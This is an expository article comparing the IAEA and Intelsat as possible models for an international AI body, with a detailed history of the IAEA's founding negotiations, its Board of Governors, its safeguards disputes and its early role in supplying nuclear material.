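# The IAEA and Intelsat as precedents for an international AI institution

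## Why the IAEA and Intelsat are cited as models for an AI body

During the Cold War, governments set up two international organisations to manage new and strategically important technologies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear energy and Intelsat for communications satellites. People who want an international body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite both as evidence that states of very unequal power can agree to create one.

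The IAEA is the much better known precedent. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, cited it before the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea a few weeks later. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the IAEA is a frequent model in them. Intelsat has fewer advocates. Forethought, a research organisation that considers the model neglected, makes the case for it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Interest in some kind of new body has since grown, and in October 2026 around 400 scientists signed an open letter asking for one, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

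### An inspecting body and a building body

The IAEA is an intergovernmental agency in Vienna. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957, once eighteen states had ratified it. Article II requires the agency to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. The agency enforces that condition through safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Since 1970 a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), has obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards. By December 2025 the agency had 181 members and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

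Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization) was closer to a jointly owned utility. The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and run a single global system of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for the satellite service they used. They received a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. A private American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), managed the system at first and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to carry the broadcast of the moon landing. It remained an intergovernmental organisation until it was privatised in 2001.

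The IAEA assists and checks what others build, while Intelsat commissioned and owned a system. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides the jobs an AI institution might do into two groups. The first is developing and spreading the technology, and the second is making rules and monitoring compliance. The IAEA does not fit entirely in the second group. Its Statute allows it to acquire its own facilities and to take in fissionable material from one member for delivery to another, and the paper cites its nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for a body that would widen access to AI. But writers on AI mostly turn to the nuclear models when they want standards, monitoring and verification, as Hatz observes, and they have the IAEA's inspectorate in mind.

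The two kinds of body would require different agreements. An inspecting body would let today's AI developers continue their work and send inspectors to check on them, so its founders would have to agree on what inspectors may see and what happens when they find a breach. If the body instead built and owned the most advanced systems itself, the founders would have to decide who pays, who controls the systems and what happens to the companies already building them.

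### What an AI body would govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some scholars reserve the term for models whose abilities could seriously threaten public safety. Forethought's proposal concerns a later development, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

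Developers need a great deal of compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) to train such models. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

An international body would find compute easier to control than model weights. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Forethought says that nobody can currently replace TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures advanced chips, or ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines for producing them. Researchers have therefore compared compute with uranium, as something a regulator could count and withhold. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, develop this comparison but also describe its limits. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. Nuclear technology also has no real equivalent of released weights, which could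 spread a dangerous capability despite every control on hardware.

At present, a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, hold both the weights of the leading AI models and the processors used for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish weights for anyone to download. According to Forethought, almost all of the processors used for AI are privately owned.

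Governments controlled nuclear and satellite technology much more than they control AI. States held most of the risky nuclear technology when they laid the foundations of the nuclear order in the mid-1950s, as Röhrlich notes, and the US government developed much of the early satellite technology and had a monopoly on the rockets. Companies own most AI technology today, so a government that signed an AI treaty would need domestic law, or a bargain with those companies, to keep its promises.

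In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. Foreign customers who had built on those models had no vote in the decision. Much of the appeal of an international body to countries without frontier developers is that it would give them a vote.

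### Three questions about a founding

A body's founding design is the set of choices its creators make at the start: who negotiates, who may join, how votes are counted, who gets the technology, and how the terms can later be changed. Three questions cover most of these choices.

The IAEA came out of a conference of some eighty states. For Intelsat, the United States deliberately limited the talks to a few allies and kept the UN out. Forethought treats the small group as one reason Intelsat was set up quickly. That may be right, but how much faster Intelsat was depends on the starting date. The United States had not discussed its plan with any other country before August 1962, and the agreements were ready for signature two years later. Counted from the public announcement, however, Intelsat took longer than the IAEA. It took three years and three months, from Kennedy's speech in May 1961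 to August 1964, while the IAEA took two years and ten months, from Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to the opening of its Statute for signature in October 1956. Röhrlich counts from the end of the Second World War and finds that the first nuclear authority took over a decade.

The IAEA was open from the start to every member of the UN or its specialised agencies, and each member has one vote in its General Conference. Strong states gained influence in other ways. The Statute reserves seats on the agency's Board of Governors for the members most advanced in atomic technology, and it could not enter into force until at least three of five named powers (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) had ratified it. Intelsat favoured strong states openly by tying votes to use of the system, which gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes at the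 outset. Comparing only the voting formulas would therefore miss much of how each body distributed power.

An international body can set different terms for letting members use a technology, own the equipment, or learn how to make it. A state that receives materials for an IAEA project must promise to keep them out of military use and must admit inspectors. If it breaks the promise, the Board of Governors can call for the materials to be returned. A similar arrangement could work for AI where a country uses a model through the developer's servers, since the developer can cut the connection. An AI body could not take back weights that a country had already copied, so its founders would have to be surer of the recipients before letting it distribute them.

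### When a precedent is informative

Many organisations have handled new technologies, and some resemblance to AI is easy to find in most of these cases, so resemblance alone is not enough reason to borrow an organisation's design.

For either body to be a good model, its founders should have faced a bargaining problem similar to the one facing the founders of an AI body. The similarity depends on who held something the others wanted and how well each side could manage without a deal. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite system alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but gave up the idea because they lacked the technology. The United States leads in AI too, but it depends on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers, which gives allies more leverage than they had over Intelsat. China is also a serious competitor in AI, as the Soviet Union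 never was in communications satellites. The IAEA's founders included both superpowers. Which of the two cases is closer to AI therefore depends on whether the new body is for the United States and its friends or for its rivals as well, a political choice that has not yet been made.

Intelsat is also unusually instructive because there is evidence of what might have happened without it. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned its own global satellite system, and Forethought argues that without Intelsat the likely outcome was an AT&T monopoly serving mainly rich countries. Researchers can compare that plan with the system that was actually built. They can't do the same for the IAEA, because nobody can observe how many states would have built nuclear weapons without it. Hatz lists the absence of counterfactuals among the standing limits of reasoning from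 nuclear history.

A borrowed lesson should also link a particular choice to a particular outcome, and this is where most are weakest. Intelsat's weighted voting formula guaranteed the United States a majority, and the organisation adopted the kind of satellite that Washington preferred, in a high orbit that keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. It is unclear whether the votes caused this, because Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the founding agreements existed, and most decisions of Intelsat's early governing committee were unanimous. The voting weights may have shaped what members proposed, or the American technological lead might have produced the same result under almost any formula. The facts here about Intelsat come from Forethought, which favours Intelsat as a model, so its explanation of why Intelsat worked calls for more caution than its account of what Intelsat did.

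These demanding tests apply only to some uses of history. Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can serve AI policy even where the technologies differ greatly. Analysts can use them to describe strategic rivalry, identify approaches likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Even a failed plan can serve these purposes, though it cannot show that a voting rule or an inspection right will work again.

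The IAEA and Intelsat are a very small sample. They differ in technology, decade, membership, voting and purpose, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one choice. Adding cases helps a little, provided they include failures. Writers looking for a model naturally turn to organisations that were created and lasted, which makes those organisations' designs look better than they are. Leaving out failures would be a serious mistake in the nuclear field. Before anyone proposed the IAEA, American officials had proposed a far stronger body that would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself, but it was never created. A reader who knows only the IAEA might conclude that states will accept international control of a dangerous technology, when they accepted only a much weaker form of it.

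Hindsight also hides how uncertain the founders of the nuclear order were. Röhrlich writes that the prospects of nuclear energy looked as unclear to them as those of AI look now, and that several of them doubted anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. States adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable, and have kept changing them. The Union of International Associations' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists amendments to the Statute in 1963, 1973 and 1989, so the present rules for the agency's Board of Governors are not the ones the founders signed. The inspectorate has changed more than the text. The Statute by itself gave inspectors a right of entry only for projects the agency assisted or where the states concerned had asked for safeguards. In 2025, the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and maintained nearly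 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

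## From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA Statute, 1946–1957

The IAEA came out of the second American attempt to put nuclear energy under international control. The first, the Baruch Plan of 1946, proposed a much stronger authority and had failed by the end of the decade. President Eisenhower began the second with a speech in December 1953. The resulting Statute required much less of its members, and 81 states approved it in October 1956.

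The main histories of these negotiations come from people who took part in them. Fischer (*History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*) helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency until the early 1980s. Bechhoefer and Stein (*Atoms for Peace*, 1957) had advised the American side, though they quote the conference records at length. Their accounts of Soviet and Indian reasoning are therefore mostly second-hand.

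### The Baruch Plan

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, advised President Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about limiting the atomic bomb. He thought Moscow would not take seriously a proposal from a group of nations. Truman instead joined Britain and Canada in taking the question to the United Nations, and in January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union insisted that the commission work under the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, and the United States and Britain agreed.

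A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had launched a large public power scheme in Tennessee, drew up the American position. The difficulty was that fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) can fuel a reactor or serve as the explosive in a bomb. The committee's report of March 1946 concluded that inspection would not be enough as long as national governments ran the plants. It recommended that an international authority own or control every activity that produced fissile material, including all but harmless reactors, and license and inspect other nuclear activities. Once the authority was working effectively, the United States would stop making nuclear weapons, destroy its existing ones and hand over what it knew.

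The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN commission in June 1946. He named the new body the International Atomic Development Authority and proposed that it first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. His main addition to the committee's report was to insist that the authority be able to punish states that broke the rules, and that no state be able to veto the punishment.

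Andrei Gromyko, replying for the Soviet Union on 19 June, reversed the order of the steps. States would first outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy them all within three months of the ban's entry into force. The commission would work out controls only after that. Since only the United States had any weapons, it would have disarmed before any inspections began. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the authority was working, while the Soviet Union gave up the chance to build its own.

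At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing, because no plan could work without Soviet consent. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of national reports and international inspection. Fischer compares it to the system the NPT later created, except that it would have covered the United States and the Soviet Union as well. The United States and its allies rejected the controls as too weak. The commission gave up in 1949 after some 200 sessions.

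Fischer attributes the failure mainly to how much power states would have had to surrender. He argues that neither Stalin nor the rulers of many other countries would ever have surrendered so much. The Soviet government particularly objected to losing the veto, since it expected the great powers to keep order by agreement among themselves. Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb, and two weeks after Hiroshima he put the head of his secret police in charge of building one.

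American conduct suggests a further explanation. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the team that built the first bomb, distrusted Baruch and thought his proposals unrealistic. In July 1946, when the UN debate had barely begun, Congress passed the McMahon Act. It banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed, and it made an early surrender of American weapons virtually impossible without a new law. The United States, Britain and Canada also set out to buy up the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, so that other countries would have to renounce nuclear weapons to get any.

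Both governments were thus keeping their options open while they negotiated. Given the Soviet bomb programme, removing Baruch's penalty clause probably would not have saved the plan. Even a plan with a veto would have required Stalin to stop work on a weapon that the United States already had.

### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested nuclear weapons, so secrecy had failed too. American policymakers had also concluded that it was too late to verify disarmament, because inspectors could not rule out that either superpower had hidden weapons or fissile material. American companies worried about losing reactor sales to British and Canadian competitors. Stalin died in March 1953, two months after Eisenhower took office, so both superpowers had new leaders.

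On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the governments principally involved, including the Soviet Union, each contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it to peaceful uses, particularly electricity for regions short of power. The contributions were also meant to shrink the military stockpiles. Fischer, in *Looking back*, describes the aim as leaving neither superpower with enough fissile material for a surprise knock-out blow.

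To avoid the fate of the Baruch Plan, Eisenhower said that states could begin without agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection. His speech did not mention safeguards, but according to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), the need for them was at least implicit, since somebody would have to make sure that material given for peaceful use was not put back into weapons. The department's officials valued the speech as propaganda because it helped to counter a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons.

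To work as disarmament, the plan needed the Soviet Union to give up material it was short of. The United States eventually pledged 5,000 kilograms of fissile uranium-235 and offered to match what other states gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Fischer calls the idea a technical fix that could not replace a political decision to reduce arsenals. Neither superpower had made that decision, and under Eisenhower the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700.

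### The decision to go ahead without Moscow

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles opened private talks with the Soviet ambassador on 11 January 1954. The Soviet government wanted meetings on the new agency to alternate with meetings on banning the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted communist China to take part in the wider negotiations as one of five powers with a special responsibility for peace. Dulles refused to attend any conference with the Chinese communists on that basis.

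In March the United States sent Moscow an outline of the agency. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, replied in April that the small amounts of material that states might donate would not reduce the amount going into weapons. He added that power reactors produce weapons material as a by-product, so spreading them would increase the world's supply. Gerard Smith, an American arms control negotiator, later recalled having to explain to a doubtful Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread of weapons material, the Americans could only answer that ways could be found.

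On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with other countries if necessary. This changed the agency's purpose, because a bank without Soviet material could not reduce both arsenals, and there was little point in putting American material into it. In November the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency might instead act as a clearing house, matching requests with suppliers without taking custody of any material.

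The Soviet position softened in stages. At the end of November 1954, Moscow stopped requiring a pledge against the use of nuclear weapons before it would discuss peaceful uses. On 4 December it joined the General Assembly's unanimous vote for the agency. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and offered its 50 kilograms.

It is uncertain why the Soviet Union agreed to join. Stalin's death cannot be the whole explanation, since his successors had resisted the plan for more than a year. By mid-1955, however, the agency was likely to be created even if the Soviet Union stayed out, and others would then have written its rules. The expert talks on safeguards in Geneva, which American officials thought might have influenced Moscow, took place in late August, after the Soviet Union had agreed to join. They may help to explain why the Soviet government, which in July still seemed to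 favour a clearing house, by October supported an agency that would hold material and employ inspectors.

### A draft by eight states

The United States chose its negotiating partners in the summer of 1954. It first approached Britain and Canada, with which it had the closest nuclear ties, and with their agreement added France, Belgium and South Africa. Australia and Portugal joined later, so the group included every country outside the Soviet bloc that produced substantial amounts of uranium. The eight states planned to agree on a text, establish the agency and only then invite others to join.

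American officials considered adding Brazil and India that autumn. They recognised that the group would have trouble at the UN, because it had no Latin American member and only Australia and South Africa to represent Asia and Africa. They decided against it, partly because they thought eight countries were already a lot to draft a treaty. The United States, Britain and Canada did most of the early drafting and showed the others a text in March 1955.

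The eight states argued most about the agency's Board of Governors. Since a few states would supply nearly all the nuclear material, the group considered giving members votes in proportion to their contributions. The negotiators dropped the idea because experts advised that comparing the value of different kinds of material would be too difficult, not because they objected to unequal votes. They also considered naming permanent members, but other countries were likely to develop large nuclear programmes, a permanent member might contribute little, and all eight wanted permanent seats.

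On 22 August 1955 the group sent its draft to the 84 states that then belonged to the UN or its specialised agencies. The draft proposed a Board of 16:

- five seats for the leading contributors of fissile material and technical assistance;
- five seats for eight named uranium producers to share;
- six seats for members elected by the General Conference.

Suppliers would thus have held ten of the 16 seats. The agency would have needed only eight ratifications to come into existence, including at least three from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Canada and France. The eight states that wrote the draft could therefore have founded it by themselves.

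### The enlargement to twelve

Countries outside the group objected to this procedure in the General Assembly that autumn. Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots", and asked for adequate Asian, African and Latin American representation on the Board. The negotiators responded by promising a conference where all prospective members could discuss the text.

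The Soviet Union had sent comments on the draft and proposed that the eight states meet with it and Czechoslovakia. To stop Moscow from taking the initiative, the United States issued the invitations in October 1955 and added Brazil and India. The twelve states began meeting in Washington on 27 February 1956 and unanimously approved a revised draft on 18 April (US State Department, *Working Level Meeting on the Draft Statute*, 1956).

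The Soviet Union got some of what it asked for. The August draft let any party take a dispute over the Statute to the International Court of Justice, but the twelve made the court's jurisdiction voluntary. They also accepted a Soviet proposal that the agency report to the Security Council on matters affecting international peace. They did not accept Soviet requests to let any state join, whether or not it belonged to the UN system, or to give all five permanent members of the Security Council permanent seats on the Board.

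India and Brazil were the first developing countries to influence the text. Under India's new formula, the Board grew from 16 seats to 23, and its elected members from six to ten. Brazil secured a clause allowing the agency to help members find outside money for projects. The chief executive, whom the eight had called a General Manager, became a Director General, as in other UN bodies.

The draft also became much more detailed about inspection, since the eight had described safeguards only in general terms. Soviet participation made an agency that held nuclear material a serious possibility again, and American officials used the months before the Washington meeting to write a full set of safeguards, which they considered the minimum needed for the United States to supply the agency. The larger group therefore produced stronger inspection rules than the smaller one, even though two of its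 new members, India and the Soviet Union, tried to limit them.

### The conference of 1956

Eighty-two states met at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956. The twelve had written the rules of procedure, which protected their draft. Amendments were due by midnight on 2 October and needed the approval of two-thirds of the participating states. The twelve generally defended the text together and warned that changes would upset a delicate compromise.

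The other states still had some influence. They proposed most of the amendments, and according to Bechhoefer and Stein the conference adopted about half of those that came to a vote. It strengthened the General Conference, expanded the role of training, and changed the safeguards provisions, but it did not change the composition of the Board. The conference approved the complete text on 23 October, and seventy states signed the Statute when it opened for signature three days later.

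Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, wrote that "the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded." They may have succeeded partly because joining committed a state to so little. Every member had to pay its share of the administrative costs and was encouraged to provide information it considered helpful. It did not have to contribute material or buy through the agency, and it had to admit inspectors only if it asked for assistance or safeguards.

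### Membership, ratification and China

A state could become an initial member if it belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies, signed the Statute within ninety days and ratified it. Later applicants needed a recommendation from the Board and the approval of the General Conference. Eighty-seven states qualified for initial membership. The People's Republic of China, North Korea, East Germany, Mongolia and communist North Vietnam did not, because they belonged to neither the UN nor any of its specialised agencies. Fischer notes that the United States commonly used this requirement to exclude the People's Republic and East Germany.

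The conference in New York also had to decide who represented China. The Soviet Union, with the support of Czechoslovakia and India, argued that only the People's Republic could do so. The United States supported the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, and won. For the next 15 years, the dispute returned at every General Conference and whenever the Republic of China was elected to the Board. Each time, the United States gathered enough votes to block the Soviet proposal. In 1971 the Board followed the UN General Assembly in recognising the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative.

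The People's Republic tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 but did not decide to join the agency until 1983, so a nuclear-armed state remained outside it for almost two decades. The membership dispute explains this absence only until 1971, since Beijing could have joined after that.

The final Statute raised the number of ratifications needed from eight to eighteen, so the original drafters could no longer found the agency alone. It still required ratification by at least three of Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, so neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could block the agency on its own by refusing to ratify. Fischer counts 26 ratifications by the day the Statute came into force. That was eight more than the minimum, so the Statute had probably been held up until enough of the five powers ratified.

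### How the Board of Governors was composed

The Indian formula divided the world into eight regions. It split Europe into west and east, separated North America from Latin America, and treated Africa and the Middle East as one region. The other three were South Asia, the Far East, and South East Asia together with the Pacific. Seats went first to the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials" (chiefly natural uranium and thorium). The formula named no countries, but everyone understood the five to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

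The formula gave seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors to the five members most advanced in nuclear technology, which came from three regions, and to the most advanced member in each of the other five regions. Two more seats went to uranium producers, with Belgium alternating with Portugal, and Czechoslovakia with Poland. Another went to a supplier of technical assistance, and the negotiators expected Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to take turns in it. The General Conference elected the remaining ten board members for two-year terms.

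| Basis for the seat | Seats | Members of the first Board |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide | 5 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in a region without one of those five | 5 | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Other uranium producers | 2 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Sweden |
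| Elected by the General Conference | 10 | One from each region except North America, and three from any region |

A Preparatory Commission filled the 13 reserved seats in 1957, and each outgoing Board filled them after that. The leading states had no legal right to a permanent seat, but they could expect to keep one as long as they remained technically ahead. The arrangement also benefited the twelve states that negotiated it. Nine could expect continuous seats, and Belgium, Portugal and Czechoslovakia could expect to serve every other year.

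Several African and Asian states tried to improve their representation at the New York conference. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment that received 26 votes for and 26 against, with 18 abstentions, short of the two-thirds it needed. A Liberian amendment lost by 31 votes to 15. The United States and the Soviet Union both urged delegates to leave the formula alone. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, admitted that his government did not like every part of it, but said that reopening one article would lead other delegations to reopen more. The conference then approved the whole article by 71 votes to one.

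The conference made two concessions to the critics. It agreed to put a general review of the Statute on the agenda of the fifth General Conference, although the members later decided not to hold the review. It also gave all six of its own seats on the Preparatory Commission to African, Asian and Latin American states.

The formula lasted because it could accommodate new nuclear powers without naming them. Amendments that took effect in 1963 and 1973 increased the Board from 23 seats to 25 and then to 34, and the addition of China in the 1980s brought it to 35. The leading group grew from five members to ten. Of the states that could expect continuous seats in 1956, only South Africa has lost its place, from 1977 to 1995. Australia has kept its seat without any nuclear power plants, because uranium production counts towards a country's nuclear standing.

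### The Board and the General Conference

Every member sits in the General Conference, which meets once a year, but the Board of Governors makes most of the agency's decisions. The Board approves safeguards agreements and projects, appoints inspectors and judges whether a state has broken its obligations. In most UN specialised agencies, by contrast, the full membership has the final authority.

The Board and the General Conference share power. The Board drafts the budget and the General Conference must approve it, with a two-thirds majority required in each. The General Conference can send the draft back with recommendations but cannot change it. The Soviet Union tried to raise the majority for the budget to three-quarters, which would have made it easier for a minority to block spending, but the conference refused. The General Conference can admit a new member, suspend a persistent violator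 or approve a Director General only after the Board has acted.

The negotiators gave the Board this authority because they expected a few states to provide almost all the material, and those states wanted control over its use. They also argued that a large annual meeting could not handle technical decisions that might not be able to wait a year. Bechhoefer and Stein found that the General Conference gained power as more countries joined the negotiations. In New York, Indonesia and Pakistan won the Conference the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Statute, make recommendations to the membership, and decide questions that the Board referred to it. These changes gave the wider membership more chances to apply pressure, but the Board could still act on safeguards without the Conference's consent.

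Members can amend the Statute if two-thirds of the General Conference approve the change and two-thirds of all members then ratify it. No state has a veto. A member that cannot accept an amendment may leave, but it must still honour its existing agreements with the agency.

### The quarrel over safeguards

While preparing for the New York conference, American officials faced a problem that the 1953 speech had avoided. Spreading nuclear technology would also spread the means of making bombs, and they did not know whether inspection could prevent this. They considered adding radioactive markers to nuclear material to make it easier to track, but this proved impractical. One task force estimated that a moderate-sized chemical plant would need forty full-time inspectors. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that the United States should not abandon the policy, because suppliers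 less worried about weapons would take its place.

The American proposals followed the inspection terms the United States was already writing into its bilateral nuclear agreements. The agency could examine the design of plants, require operating records and reports, and approve the methods used to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Its inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" as needed to account for the material. The most advanced nuclear powers were unlikely to need the agency's help, so they would supply material and sit on the Board without having to accept inspection.

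India led the opposition. Bhabha, a physicist who had presided over the 1955 UN conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, objected that safeguards on natural uranium supplied by the agency would favour countries with their own deposits, which could run reactors without inspection. India also objected to safeguards that followed the material through each new generation of fuel, because a country that needed the agency's help to start its nuclear programme would never be free of inspection.

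Bhabha's third complaint was that the draft gave the agency an almost unrestricted right to decide what happened to the plutonium produced in reactors under its safeguards. He argued that this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board, to dominate the countries they were supposed to help. Several other developing countries compared the safeguards to colonialism.

India also questioned whether the rules would achieve their purpose. Its delegate suggested that countries with military nuclear programmes should receive no help from the agency, because even if such a country used the agency's material only in civilian reactors, it could put more of its own material into weapons. This was a strong objection, since inspectors who tracked only the agency's material would find nothing wrong. But India also had its own interests to protect. It planned to use natural uranium in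 its CIRUS reactor, and in the Washington talks it had tried to postpone discussion of safeguards until the agency could negotiate them case by case.

The United States answered that countries should not be able to stockpile more weapons-grade material than they could use for peaceful purposes. Britain, Canada and most of the twelve supported this position. France sided with India on natural uranium, partly because it resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union accepted safeguards in principle but warned about sovereignty.

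The debate took up about half of the New York conference before the French and Swiss delegations found a compromise. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards. A country could keep the plutonium its reactors produced, under safeguards, if it needed it for research or for reactors it had or was building. It had to deposit any surplus with the agency, which had to return it promptly when the country had a permitted use for it. India could thus keep the plutonium it was able to use, but it did not get the exemption from safeguards it wanted. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, countries could use very little plutonium with the technology of the time, so they would have had to surrender most of what they produced.

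India had already obtained another limit in Washington, a phrase restricting the agency's rights and duties to safeguards relevant to a particular project or arrangement. In New York, Thailand proposed letting any state request safeguards on its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected. The clause later became a legal basis for the much wider safeguards under the NPT.

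The Statute also settled how the agency should respond to violations. Baruch had insisted on punishments that no great power could block, but the founders of the IAEA reached agreement without them. Under the Statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that there was a violation, it tells the state to comply and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also stop assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and begin the process of suspending the state from membership. No state can veto these steps, but the agency cannot seize material from a government that refuses to return it. Any stronger action would have to come from the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

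### The first General Conference

The Preparatory Commission, made up of the twelve negotiating states and the six chosen in New York, drew up the agency's first programme and budget. The commission was cautious about nuclear power and expected most of the early technical work to involve the use of radioactive materials in medicine, agriculture and other fields. It also recommended training people from developing countries and preparing to store nuclear material and employ inspectors. It proposed a regular budget of just under $3.5 million for 1958.

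The first General Conference opened in Vienna on 1 October 1957 with 54 member states. Austria had campaigned for the headquarters, and both superpowers accepted Vienna as a neutral city between their spheres of influence. Choosing a Director General was harder. Many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States proposed Sterling Cole, an influential member of Congress. The Soviet delegation said it preferred a neutral candidate but did not insist on a vote. Apparently in return, a Czechoslovak ambassador became the first chairman of the Board of Governors.

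## How the IAEA has handled access to nuclear technology

The IAEA opened in Vienna in October 1957. Governments had designed it to supply nuclear material and to inspect what recipients did with it, but in its first years it did very little of either. Its supply role remained small. Its inspection role grew, but mostly after something had gone wrong, and inspectors did not get their broadest powers until 1997.

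### Assistance in return for inspection

A member country that wants help with a nuclear project applies to the Board of Governors under Article XI of the IAEA Statute. The Board considers whether the project is technically sound, whether the country could get the money and material elsewhere, and whether the country has special needs because it is in a poorer region. If the Board approves, the country signs an agreement that commits it to peaceful use and to inspection under Article XII.

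Under Article IX of the IAEA Statute, members notify the agency of the nuclear material they are prepared to provide, and either keep it until someone needs it or place it in the agency's depots. They cannot reserve it for a particular project. Article III forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance that conflict with the Statute. Under Article XIV, all members share the cost of inspecting the agency's projects, much as they share the cost of the UN, so a poor country that asks for help does not have to bear the full cost of its own inspections.

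A country that could make nuclear material itself or buy it elsewhere had no obligations to the agency. The agency could therefore inspect only the projects it attracted, plus any plants that states voluntarily opened to it under the clause Thailand had proposed.

### Why the bank of nuclear material hardly functioned

By April 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had pledged the agency a total of 5,140 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the British parliamentary record, Hansard's *HC Deb 14 April 1960 vol 621 c158W* (1960). This included 70 kilograms that the United States had added to its original offer, equal to the Soviet and British pledges combined. All three countries had signed supply agreements with the agency on 11 May 1959, as the IAEA's *The Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials* (1959) shows.

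Countries requested very little of this material. The first request came from Japan, which asked for three tons of natural uranium for a research reactor. The agency invited tenders, and Canada, which was not among the three countries with agreements, supplied the uranium free. The IAEA described the procedure as "rather ad hoc". The shipment contained roughly 21 kilograms of uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The agency later arranged other supplies, mostly small amounts of fuel for research reactors, but it never became the world's bank for fissile material. Fischer describes the Statute's clauses on storing and guarding such material as long forgotten.

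The plan assumed that nuclear material would be scarce. By 1957 there was a glut, and nuclear power that could compete on price was much further off than Eisenhower had supposed. Countries that wanted material could get it more easily from a friendly government than from the agency. In February 1956 the United States had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for peaceful use abroad. It offered the agency a quarter of this and kept the rest for its own agreements.

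Those agreements offered benefits the agency could not match. The United States offered grants of $350,000 towards research reactors and had committed to 16 of them by September 1958. Iran was among the applicants. Recipients had to accept American controls against military use, but they dealt with one rich supplier instead of an international board that was still arguing about its own rules. American officials also saw direct help as a way to show friendly countries the value of staying close to Washington. The Soviet Union made its own arrangements with its allies, including China.

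In Western Europe the agency faced a rival inspectorate. Six countries had founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which drew up a safeguards system in 1958 while the agency was still debating one. The United States accepted Euratom's inspections of the material it supplied to those countries. Fischer concludes that this shut the IAEA out of the region where nuclear power seemed most likely to flourish outside the United States. Other nuclear material crossed borders without any safeguards.

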